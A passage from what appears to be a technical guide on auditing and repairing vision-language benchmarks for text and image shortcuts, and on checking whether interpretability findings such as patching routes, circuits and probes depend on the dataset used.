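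Aflalo, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024), in *FiVL*, covered only the part of the image that holds the evidence. GPT-4o read each question and answer without the image and picked out the words that seemed to depend on it, such as "surfboard". Other models then found the corresponding region, and the experimenters masked it. They calculated a visual reliance score:

Visual reliance = (accuracy on original − accuracy on masked image) / accuracy on original

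A mask could also lower accuracy just by damaging the picture, so the control was a mask of the same size at a random position.

| Model | Dataset | Evidence covered | Random region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 (13B) | VQA v2 | 0.72 | −0.05 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (13B) | GQA | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | VQA v2 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | GQA | 0.38 | 0.03 |

Covering the evidence in the image reduced LLaVA's accuracy on VQA v2 by 72%, while random masks did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the masks generally covered something the models used. The result applies only to the 40% of VQA v2 questions that remained after Aflalo and colleagues dropped those for which their method found no key words or region.

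Like the mirage score, this measure includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 80% on yes/no questions and falls to 50% with the evidence covered, its visual reliance is only 0.375, even though it now does no better than chance. Scores from datasets with different chance levels are therefore hard to compare. Covering the evidence can also change the right answer. If a mask hides the only dog in a picture, a model that uses the image correctly should answer "no" when asked whether there is a dog.

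Mask quality is another limit. People who checked a sample from a training set made with the same method judged only 58% of the regions relevant to the chosen words. Abstract phrases such as "mental game" have no clear location in an image. If accuracy barely falls when a region is covered, the mask may have missed the evidence, or the model may have found the answer elsewhere. Builders can avoid misplaced masks by using rendered drawings, because they know exactly where each object is. A rectangular mask is safer than one that follows an object's edges, because the outline could identify the object.

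### Why a low blind score doesn't prove that vision is needed

A blind score can be low because the auditing model was too weak to find the shortcut. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, so both appeared equally free of shortcuts. Training on the test set then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench, but only 5.4 on MMStar. The Test-set Stress-Test has the same limit, since a stronger model might learn patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

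It helps to use at least two auditing models. Testing the VLM under study without the images shows whether it can already guess the answers, and testing the strongest available model the same way gives a better idea of whether the text contains them.

Judging individual questions is harder still. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had people label 3,000 questions by whether they could be answered from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. Labels based on comparing models' accuracy with different inputs matched the human labels on 35% to 50% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Random labels would match 25%. A more elaborate method, which also estimated how much information each input contained, matched 55% to 69%.

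Weak models contribute to these errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models read molecular diagrams badly, a question may seem to need both the image and the text when the image would be enough. Human labels can also be wrong, because someone who happens to know the answer will judge that the text is sufficient. Blind tests are therefore more reliable for estimating how much of a dataset can be answered without the image than for establishing whether a particular question needs it.

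Even with a better auditing model, a text-only test can't detect shortcuts that involve the image. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated an equivalent problem with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They made three copies of each pair, one for each answer, and replaced the first sentence in each copy with its answer. A model that reads only the second sentence can't beat chance, because the same sentence appears with all three answers, but a model that reads both can answer correctly by copying the first.

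Image pairs have the same structure, so they automatically pass a text-only test, whatever the quality of the images. If a dataset builder made every blue cube by editing a photograph of a red one, and the editing left a faint blur, a model could answer "blue" whenever it detected the blur, which would require the image but not the cube's colour.

A shortcut can also be split between the image and the text. Feng and colleagues built a second version of SNLI in which each sentence contained a code word. Neither word revealed the answer alone, but the two together did. A visual dataset could have the same fault by accident. In this invented example, the builder has varied the wording of the question and the background of the picture:

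| Wording | Light background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| "What colour is the shape?" | Red | Blue |
| "Which colour is the shape?" | Blue | Red |

If all four combinations are equally common, neither the wording nor the background alone helps predict the answer. But a model that combines them can answer every question without using the shape.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI data. A model that read only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, removing about 15% of the errors. One of the questions it now got right was whether "The young boy is crying" contradicts a sentence ending in "camera". Children near cameras in the training data tended to be smiling, although the word "camera" alone doesn't settle the question.

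A builder can look for visual shortcuts of this kind by combining two of the tests above. The builder first covers the evidence in every image, such as the coloured shape, with a rectangle of fixed size and position, then trains a VLM on the questions and covered images, keeping pairs together and testing on held-out folds. If the VLM beats chance, something outside the rectangle predicts the answer, either alone or in combination with the wording. Adding one simple image feature at a time, such as average brightness, to a text-only model can then help identify the cue. The covered-image test would still miss shortcuts inside the rectangle. If the blue shapes are slightly larger than the red ones, for example, the builder would find this only by measuring the shapes.

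## Removing or rewriting questions that text can answer

Once an audit has found questions that a model can answer without the image, the builder can delete them, rebalance the answers, rewrite the questions or replace the images. In CV-Bench, for example, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions about them, so deleting 56 of the 60 would leave four questions with each answer. Adding 56 photographs in which something else is closer than the books would balance the answers without losing any questions. The builder could also ask a different question about the same photographs, or pair each photograph with one for which the same question has the opposite answer. Builders often start with deletion because it needs no new material.

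### Filtering with a panel of language models

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* describes how the 2024 benchmark MMStar was built from 22,401 questions in six older benchmarks. Eight text-only language models tried every question, and the builders kept the 11,607 that at most two models got right. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these, checking that each answer depended on the image.

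A filter like this also discards valid questions. If eight models guess at random among four options, three or more will be right on 32% of the questions. Losing them matters little when the pool of questions is large, but it would hurt a builder who has only a few hundred images.

After the filtering, 22 text-only models scored at most 26.4% on MMStar, where chance is 24.6%. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the remaining questions require vision. Eight of the 22 models had done the filtering, which kept only questions that at most two of them answered correctly, so their average could hardly exceed 25%. The other 14 had at most 13 billion parameters and may have lacked the knowledge to use the remaining text shortcuts.

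In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a filter that was less likely to remove sound questions. They had four text-only models answer each MMMU question ten times, and removed the question if at least three models got it right more than five times. A model guessing randomly among four options would get more than five of ten right only 2% of the time, so this rule removes almost nothing because of lucky guesses. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, expanded the options from four to ten, and dropped another 70 questions during review.

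Extra options make guessing harder, but they don't help when the model can answer from its training. In one of Yue and colleagues' examples, a figure shows the five stages of a bacteriophage infection, and each option lists the stages in a different order. Llama 3 70B responded that it couldn't see the figure, then chose the biologically correct order. Adding six more wrong orders wouldn't have prevented this, but shuffling the labels in the figure would, because the correct option would no longer follow the biological order.

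By 2026, models could again answer many MMMU-Pro questions from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues found that three frontier models correctly answered between 772 and 858 of the 1,730 questions (45% to 50%) without the images. They used the version with four options, so they didn't test how well having ten options prevents this. The newer models may know more than the models used to filter the questions, or they may have seen the questions in training, since the benchmark had been public since 2024.

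### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues' own repair, B-Clean, adapts a benchmark to the models that someone wants to compare:

1. Run every candidate model on all the questions in mirage mode, without images and without saying that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one candidate answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, and remove the questions that it can then answer.
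4. Test the candidates on what remains, with the images.

They applied it, without the optional step, to MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA (questions about microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level medical questions). The candidates were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The last column shows what the procedure would remove if all three candidates guessed independently at random.

| Benchmark | Options | Questions before | Questions after | Removed | Removed with random guessers |
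|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% | 57.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% | 48.8% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% | 48.8% |

With chance level c and k guessers, the share removed by luck is

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

If a filter removes every question that at least one text-only model answers correctly, three models guessing independently among four options would remove 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, of the questions. Ten models would remove about 94%, so adding models to be thorough can discard most of the dataset by chance.

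The real models did much better than chance without images, so many of the removals were justified. For a rough estimate of how many may not have been, suppose that the text of MMMU-Pro reveals some answers to all three models, and that they guess independently on the rest. Their average blind score of 47% then implies that the text reveals about 30% of the answers. Lucky guesses would remove another 41% of the questions, for a total of about 70%, not far from the actual 75.3%. If this is roughly right, more than half of the questions that B-Clean removed from MMMU-Pro were removed only because of lucky guesses.

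The next table gives the candidates' accuracy with images before and after the cleaning, in per cent.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

The second- and third-ranked models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that text had inflated the original rankings. But the new order depends on about 5 questions out of 428 on MMMU-Pro and about 10 out of 514 on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to tell which model is better.

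### Why a cleaned score can fall below chance

GPT-5.1 answered 37 of the 240 questions in the cleaned MicroVQA correctly, or 15.4%. Random guessing among five options would average 20%, and about 95% of random guessers would score between 14.9% and 25.1%. All three models' scores are therefore consistent with guessing, although all three had scored above 60% on the full benchmark.

The way B-Clean selects questions can produce such a drop even in a dataset without shortcuts. Suppose the text reveals nothing, and a blind model gives each question a fixed guess that is right 20% of the time. With the image, the model can answer 15% of the questions and uses its guess for the others, so it scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 32%. The cleaning then removes every question on which the guess is right. The model now gets credit only for questions it can answer from the image, so its score falls to 15%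 even though its visual ability hasn't changed.

The remaining questions are probably also harder. A model that has learned the relevant biology will tend to do well with or without the image, so the cleaning removes many of the questions it is best at answering. For both reasons, the 46-point drop doesn't measure how much of GPT-5.1's original score came from text. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute, or comparing them with scores from models that took no part in the cleaning.

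Repeated sampling would reduce the number of questions removed because of lucky guesses. If the builder asked each model every question ten times, and removed a question only when a model was right at least six times, three random guessers would remove about 6% of four-option questions, instead of 58% with one attempt each. Shuffling the options between attempts would also reduce the effect of a model's tendency to choose the first one. But some questions whose answers partly leak through the text would stay in the dataset. A question that a model gets right half the time without the image has a 62% chance of passing that model's test.

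Asking a model the same question repeatedly without the image doesn't rule out a consistent guess that happens to be right. A model that always answers "red" will be right about every red cube, however many times the builder asks. The builder can only tell whether the text is leaking answers by checking how often such guesses are right across the whole dataset. If they are right no more often than chance, the builder doesn't need to remove any questions.

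### Pruning patterns that a model could learn

The filters so far remove what models can already answer. Iterative Bias Pruning, by Brown and colleagues, removes questions that a model could learn to answer from the rest of the dataset. It uses the scores from their Test-set Stress-Test, which show how well a text-only model does on a question after training on others:

1. Score every question.
2. Remove a batch of those with the highest scores.
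3. Train the text-only model again on what remains, and score the remaining questions again.
4. Repeat until the highest score is below a chosen threshold or the builder has removed as many questions as planned.

The repeated scoring matters because deleting questions can create new patterns. Suppose a dataset has 100 counting questions, and the answer is "2" for 60 of them, "3" for 30 and "4" for 10. Always answering "2" is right 60% of the time. If the builder deletes 50 of the questions with the answer "2", then always answering "3" is right on 30 of the remaining 50, which is also 60%.

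Brown and colleagues also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, a smaller version of VSI-Bench, the benchmark of questions about videos of rooms. They made it with hand-written filters instead of Iterative Bias Pruning. One filter used how close an object's size was to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

They tested the result on LLaVA-Video-7B, the video model they had finetuned on similar questions. Its blind score fell from 44.7 on the original to 32.0 on the new version, and its score with the videos fell from 57.1 to 48.7. Removing the most guessable questions should lower the blind score, so a more informative test is whether the vision gap widens more than it does after removing the same number of questions at random.

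| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions removed | Vision gap | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 12.4 | – |
| Iterative Bias Pruning, within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning, within each question type | 54.0% | 14.1–14.7 | 12.2–12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 54.0% | 16.7 | 12.4 |

So the choice of questions mattered, and the hand-written filters did better than the automatic procedure. But the gap widened most for the two models with the highest blind scores, by 4.3 points for the finetuned LLaVA-Video and 6.8 for Cambrian-S, another video model. For five other models, the change was between −0.5 and 2.2 points. The filters may have removed patterns that only the first two models had learned. For someone studying an ordinary model, the main benefit of the repair may be that a probe trained on the data has fewer such patterns to pick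 up.

There is no single right set of questions to remove. The language model's scores would remove 200 questions and the random forest's would remove 1,000, but the two sets shared only 68, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring, because only the language model's scores subtracted what the model could already answer before training. Brown and colleagues also did not rerun the stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so the filters may have created new patterns that went undetected.

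Choosing different objects can avoid the need to delete questions. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, whereas ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm. Asking about ceiling lights instead of dishwashers keeps the size task and removes most of the shortcut of guessing a typical size.

### Rewriting the questions

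Rewriting keeps the images, which is useful when they are rare or expensive. For *MicroVQA*, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) had 12 biologists write questions about microscope images, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each question. A language model then turned the experts' long answers into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o answered 93% of this first version correctly without the images, although most of the questions clearly called for them. It could often rule out the wrong options using general knowledge of biology, or because they were vaguer than the right one.

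Burgess and colleagues therefore changed the prompt so that the questions followed the principles of good exam design, and used an automated system, RefineBot, to rewrite questions and answer options to remove the shortcuts. In Asadi and colleagues' later test, the three frontier models scored between 32% and 45% on the finished benchmark without images, where chance is 20%. The earlier test used different models, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the rewriting evidently removed many shortcuts and left others. A builder would still need another round of rewriting.

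A rewritten question can reintroduce the original's shortcuts if its writer relies on the original text. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) varied what the question writer could read. For each of 540 images from existing benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions with answers. It worked from the original question, simpler questions about details of the image, both together, or the image alone. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy in per cent, the average blind score of six open models, and how many of the new answers human reviewers corrected.

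| What the author had besides the image | Qwen3.5-9B with image | Qwen3.5-9B blind | Six models blind | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original questions) | 69.3 | 8.7 | 6.4 | – |
| Original question | 45.7 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 21.9% |
| Simpler questions | 56.8 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 11.7% |
| Both | 58.7 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 11.9% |
| Nothing | 42.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 42.8% |

The questions written from the image alone were the hardest to answer without the image. But the questions from the author who saw the original question were almost as hard, so the amount of text the author saw doesn't fully explain the differences. The instructions also differed, with one prompt asking the author to make the original question more dependent on the image and others asking it to combine several simpler questions.

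The original questions needed little repair because they had open-ended answers that blind models rarely guessed. Qwen3.5-9B's vision gap was 60.6 points on the original questions and only 38.1 on those written from the image alone. The new questions were much harder even when the model saw the image, which makes them less useful for interpretability research because most experiments need a model that answers correctly.

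The corrections show that automating this step is risky. Singla and colleagues see the 42.8% correction rate as a sign of difficulty, but it also means that nearly half of the reference answers would have been wrong without human review. A patching experiment that used the uncorrected answers would often have selected cases in which the model was wrong.

### Shortcuts that remain in the image

All these repairs target questions that text can answer, so they can miss examples that a model can answer from the image without the question. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, tested 23 benchmarks by replacing the image or the question with one from another example and keeping the answer options. They took the majority vote of three open models. Accuracy is in per cent.

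| Benchmark | Nothing swapped | Wrong image | Wrong question | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 25 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| MMStar | 50 | 23 | 34 | 24 |
| MMBench (English) | 84 | 37 | 72 | 31 |
| POPE | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |

On MMStar, the models scored 10 points above the baseline when given the right image with the wrong question, but no better than the baseline when given the right question with the wrong image. On MMBench, they scored 41 points above the baseline when given only the image and answer options. Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts have replaced them with image shortcuts.

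The evidence that filtering replaces text shortcuts with image shortcuts is weaker than the evidence that image shortcuts are common, because the study mostly compares different benchmarks. Its closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between MMMU and MMMU-Pro, where the advantage from text fell from 11 points to 2, while the advantage from the image was 4 points in both. MMStar took some of its questions from MMBench, where the advantage from the image was much larger. In these cases, the filters seem to have left existing image shortcuts in place rather than created new ones.

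A builder who checks only average accuracy can also miss a shortcut that needs repair. On questions made from photographs in the COCO collection, average accuracy with the wrong image was 26%, the same as the baseline. But accuracy was 54% on questions about relative location, where the baseline was 32%, so those questions still needed work. On counting questions it was only 4%, against a baseline of 22%, possibly because the models counted the objects in the wrong picture.

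POPE avoids the image shortcut by asking questions with both "yes" and "no" answers about each picture, so the picture alone doesn't favour either answer. Image pairs prevent the question alone from favouring an answer, because the same question has a different answer for each image. A builder can combine the two methods, as in the earlier example of a circle and a square in different colours, where neither the picture nor the question alone favours "red" or "blue".

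### Repairing data meant for patching

Filtering examples one at a time will ruin a dataset of image pairs. If a blind model always answers "red" to "What colour is the cube?", it is right about the red cube and wrong about the blue one. B-Clean would delete the image of the red cube and keep the other, breaking up every such pair. A model could then learn to avoid answering "red". If a second candidate model always answered "blue", B-Clean would delete both images.

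| Repair | Possible damage | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting questions | Images lose their partners, and the mix of tasks changes | Delete whole pairs and report how many of each type remain |
| Rebalancing answers | Adding or removing single images also breaks pairs | Add or remove both members together |
| Rewriting questions | Token positions change, and the two images may get different wording | Use the same new question for both images |
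| Replacing images | Edits leave traces, and new photographs differ in background | Check the new pairs as carefully as the original ones |

It is therefore better to audit and repair the questions before making the pairs. Once every question has two images with different answers, a blind model's pair accuracy is zero, so there is no reason to remove individual examples for being easy to guess.

Deleting questions can also change the task an experiment studies. VSI-Bench-Debiased kept 212 of the 217 easy questions about relative direction, but only 54 of the 378 medium ones and 116 of the 373 hard ones. This raised the share of easy questions among the direction questions from 22% to 55%. A circuit search on the new version would mostly find how a model handles the easy questions, even if the researcher reported the result as a circuit for relative direction. Sampling the same number of questions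 from each difficulty level would prevent this, but the sample would be small because only 54 medium questions remain.

Filters like B-Clean keep only questions that the candidate models answer wrongly without the image, so the remaining data resemble a set of knowledge-conflict images. Patching on these data may pick out components that override a guess, and those components may matter less when the image and the guess agree. To check for this, an experimenter can set aside some of the deleted questions whose images show the expected answer, pair each image with one that shows a different answer, and test whether the same components matter there.

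## Checking whether the data determine the mechanism found

A dataset can pass every blind test and still give a misleading result, because a model may process the same kind of question differently when the pictures or the prompt change. An experimenter who uses only coloured shapes on a white background could correctly describe how a model locates those shapes, then wrongly claim that it locates objects in general the same way. Testing whether the mechanism is general requires repeating the analysis on different data.

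### Two routes from the picture to the answer

The model produces its answer from the last token, so information from the picture has to reach that token. Salazar and colleagues distinguish two routes. In the direct route, the information moves straight from the image tokens to the last token, late in the network. In the text-mediated route, it moves first to the question's tokens and then to the last token. Both routes start at the picture, so a text-mediated answer still depends on vision and isn't a guess from the question's wording.

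They looked for these routes in three tasks: recognition (what an object is), relations (where one object is relative to another) and localisation (where an object is in the picture). Each task had 400 drawings of coloured shapes and a set of natural images, mostly photographs. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered every question about the drawings correctly. When it was given a black image instead, it scored 24% to 25%, which is about chance (25%). The drawings therefore clearly require vision by the standards of a blind test.

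To tell the routes apart, they used pairs of images, such as one with a star above a circle and one with the star to the circle's left. They copied the values of all the question's tokens, in every layer, from the run on the second image into the run on the first. The image tokens then carried "above" while the question's tokens carried "left", so the answer showed which set of tokens the last token relied on. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-VL-4B.

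| Task | Images | Accuracy with image | Accuracy with black image | Answers that followed the question's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 100.0 | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Natural | 97.9 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| Relations | Drawings | 100.0 | 25.0 | 98.0 |
| Relations | Natural | 85.1 | 26.4 | 91.4 |
| Localisation | Drawings | 100.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | Natural | 55.7 | 22.7 | 89.9 |

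They also patched the image tokens, the question's tokens and the last token separately at each layer, and measured the effect with the restoration score. In recognition, patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer, while patching the image tokens had an effect through most of the network. In relations, the effect moved from the image tokens to the question's tokens in the middle layers, and then to the last token. Patching only the image tokens in late layers would therefore reveal the shape's identity but miss the spatial relation.

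The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model showed the same pattern. The 8-billion version departed from it most on questions about relations in drawings, where 79.5% of answers followed the question's tokens.

### The same task on different images

Localisation is the clearest case of a result that depends on the data. With the same model and the same question ("Where is the star in the image?"), the share of answers that followed the question's tokens was 0% on drawings and 89.9% on photographs. A conclusion about the route drawn from either set alone would have been wrong for the other.

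Salazar and colleagues suggest that clutter may explain the switch. A photograph usually contains several objects, so the model first has to find the one the question names. Each localisation drawing contains a single shape, so the model can report the shape's position without using its name.

Clutter is a plausible explanation, but the two sets differ in other ways too. The pairs of photographs were mirror images with only "left" and "right" as answers, whereas the shapes in the drawings moved between four positions. A simple test would be to add a second shape to each drawing and swap the two shapes within a pair. If the model switched to the text-mediated route, clutter would be enough to explain the result. If it didn't, the experimenter would have to look at the style of the pictures or the way the pairs were made.

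The switch also depends on the model. InternVL3.5-4B behaved like Qwen3-VL-4B, but LLaVA 1.5 used the text-mediated route for localisation even on drawings.

### The same task with a different prompt

The results in the table come from an open prompt that asked for a single word. Salazar and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed the permitted answers, such as "circle, square, star, triangle". Accuracy on the drawings stayed at 100%, but recognition shifted towards the text-mediated route. Patching the question's tokens in the middle layers changed many answers to the shape in the other picture, which it had never done with the open prompt. This is probably because the right word is already in the prompt, where the model can match the picture against each option.

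For relations and localisation, listing the answers changed the size of the effects but not the main route. Rewording a question without listing answers made little difference in any task. Across several wordings of the localisation question, 83.7% to 93.5% of answers about photographs followed the question's tokens.

This is a practical problem because many experimenters list the options to make answers easy to score. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in videos. Its models chose between two Italian descriptions of a short video, one correct and one with a small but important change. Testa and colleagues blocked attention to the video from one part of the prompt at a time, and found that visual information entered mainly at the answer options. They used only knockouts, so this is weaker evidence about what the models ordinarily do, but it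 fits Salazar and colleagues' patching results.

The way an experimenter scores the answers can matter as much as the prompt. Testa and colleagues scored the same task in two ways, by whether the model chose the right letter and by whether it gave the right sentence a higher probability than the wrong one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent, where chance is 50:

| Type of description | Right letter | Right sentence more probable |
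|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69 | 67 |
| Causal | 84 | 81 |
| Temporal | 77 | 43 |

In a temporal item, one sentence might begin "Right after cutting the pizza" and the other "Before cutting the pizza". The model may assign a higher probability to one of these phrases regardless of what the video shows. Testa and colleagues needed sentence probabilities for their internal analysis, and they acknowledge that their findings about temporal reasoning may partly reflect a bias toward certain words.

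### What a knockout leaves open

Salazar and colleagues also ran attention knockouts, blocking one connection at a time in all layers. The table shows the change in Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, in points.

| Task | Images | Image to last token blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to last token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Natural | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
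| Relations | Drawings | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations | Natural | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation | Drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | Natural | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Blocking the direct route did not harm recognition, although patching had indicated that recognition uses it. Salazar and colleagues attribute this to a fallback, in which the last token gets the object's identity from the question's tokens when it can't attend to the image. The noise experiment on drawings described earlier supports this, and photographs gave a similar result. The question's tokens alone were enough to recognise the object in 81.9% of cases with a noise picture and 91.7% with a black one.

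A knockout therefore shows what a model can do when part of it is disabled. Patching between two ordinary pictures comes closer to showing how the model normally works. Researchers already knew of backup components in language models, but those usually recover only part of the lost performance, whereas the fallback here preserved almost all of the accuracy.

The model could also produce these results without a fallback. Salazar and colleagues counted only the words of the question as text, and they neither patched nor blocked the special tokens that mark the chat format, such as the one that opens the model's turn. If the object's identity travels from the image to one of these tokens and then to the last token, neither patching the question's words nor blocking the last token from attending to the image would have an effect.

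The results for relations give some reason to suspect these markers. If the answer reaches the last token from the question's tokens, blocking that connection should lower accuracy sharply, but accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. Salazar and colleagues mention the special tokens and a switch to the direct route as possible explanations. Golovanevsky and colleagues also found that LLaVA's attention heads had much larger effects at the marker than at the answer word, which is another reason to test the markers. An experimenter could block the markers together with each route and see whether accuracy then falls.

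Patching is also limited, because it makes the image tokens and the question's tokens disagree, whereas they agree in an ordinary run. The result shows which tokens determine the output when the two disagree, but the others might still contribute when they agree.

A knockout can also make a connection look too important. LLaVA 1.5's patching results for recognition resembled Qwen's, but blocking the question's tokens from the image cut its accuracy on the drawings from 100% to 24.5%, exactly its blind score. A fallback can't explain this drop, because fallbacks make knockouts look harmless. The block may have disrupted LLaVA's processing in some other way, and it's hard to say which result to trust without further experiments.

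### Why two earlier studies disagreed

Before this work, two studies of LLaVA models had reached opposite conclusions. Neo and colleagues asked open questions about photographs, such as "What is on the bed?", and started the model's answer with "It is a". Stopping the last token from attending to the object's patches did the most damage when applied in the middle to late layers, which suggested that information passes directly from those patches to the last token. They also tested whether the model collects a summary of the picture in the last row of image tokens, but stopping that row from attending to the other image tokens changed nothing.

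*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) used six types of question about photographs, three of which listed the possible answers. Blocking attention from the question's tokens to the image, nine layers at a time, lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60%. Blocking attention from the last token to the image had little effect. The paper concluded that image information always reaches the last token through the text.

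Salazar and colleagues reconcile the two accounts by attributing the disagreement to differences in the data. Open questions about a single object favour the direct route, while questions about relations, or questions that list the possible answers, favour the text-mediated one. The model's ability to fall back on another route also helps explain the disagreement, because knocking out the direct route may do no harm even if the model uses that route when it is intact.

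This account probably explains much of the disagreement, but differences between models remain. Salazar and colleagues reused Neo and colleagues' questions with Qwen3-VL-4B and found that blocking the last token from the entire image slightly raised accuracy. In LLaVA, blocking just the object's patches and their neighbours had cut performance by about a third. The obvious experiment is to patch one LLaVA model on one set of photographs with both kinds of question.

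It can also be hard to tell what kind of task a question is. Salazar and colleagues apply the same explanation to a study that found a direct route for "What is the colour of the square to the left of the green square?" They class this question as recognition because the answer is a colour, but the model must use a spatial relation to find the square, so a researcher can't safely predict the route from the name of the task.

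Testing one group of tokens at a time can miss the groups' combined effect. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiments on recoloured objects, patching the question's tokens changed almost no answers, which seems to support a direct route for colour. But in Qwen2-VL, patching the image tokens alone changed only 57% of answers, while patching all tokens changed 82%, so the separate effects don't sum to the combined effect.

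### Comparing circuits found on different data

A circuit search on a second dataset rarely returns exactly the same components. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that even swapping in equivalent examples of the same concept can substantially change the circuit. The experimenter has to decide whether the difference is meaningful.

The data sometimes determine which mechanism is found. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of four text tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither direction for 7. One task listed items in boxes and asked what a certain box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of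 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a highly faithful circuit can contain a mixture of mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box-task circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks reached 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, about as good as the separate circuits or better. A visual dataset that mixed recognition with relations could likewise yield one highly faithful circuit containing separate mechanisms for each.

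Circuits can also look different while doing the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five small language models copy sequences of common or rare tokens. The 75 circuits they found differed depending on how common the tokens were. But the connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in the four larger models, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

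Transfer is a better test than overlap. An experimenter can keep only the circuit found on drawings active, measure its faithfulness on photographs, and then do the reverse. If photographs require an extra step to find the object, the circuit from photographs might work on drawings but not the other way round. It's important to keep only the selected connections, because when Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing connections of the selected components, the circuits' accuracy appeared up to 85 points higher.

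### Signals that separate mirage answers from grounded ones

The same caution applies to probes. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained theirs to detect mirage answers, which appear to rest on the image but don't, and they used a text baseline to check what the probes had learned. They built the data in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question in four ways, and the VLM answered every version with and without the image.
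2. An answer counted as a mirage if removing the image left it nearly unchanged. It counted as grounded if the model, without the image, expressed uncertainty or said it couldn't answer. They left out unclear cases.
3. If the versions of one question produced both labels, they kept one answer of each kind as a matched pair. The image was then the same and the questions almost the same.

The baseline was a Naive Bayes classifier that predicted the label from the words and word pairs in the model's reply. The table compares its accuracy with that of a linear probe on the model's main internal vectors. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The unmatched data include all the labelled answers.

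| Model | Questions | Matched: probe | Matched: words | Unmatched: probe | Unmatched: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | Radiology | 75.0 | 61.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 57.7 | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Radiology | 72.0 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 54.8 | 65.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 45.5 | 63.2 | 79.6 |

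On unmatched data, a word-count baseline beat the probe every time, so a probe trained on such data may only have learned how the model phrases its replies. On matched pairs, the probe beat the baseline, but its lead varied from 1.3 to 13 points. A probe on the outputs of Ovis's feed-forward blocks fell below the baseline on MedXpertQA, though it had only 18 matched examples to learn from.

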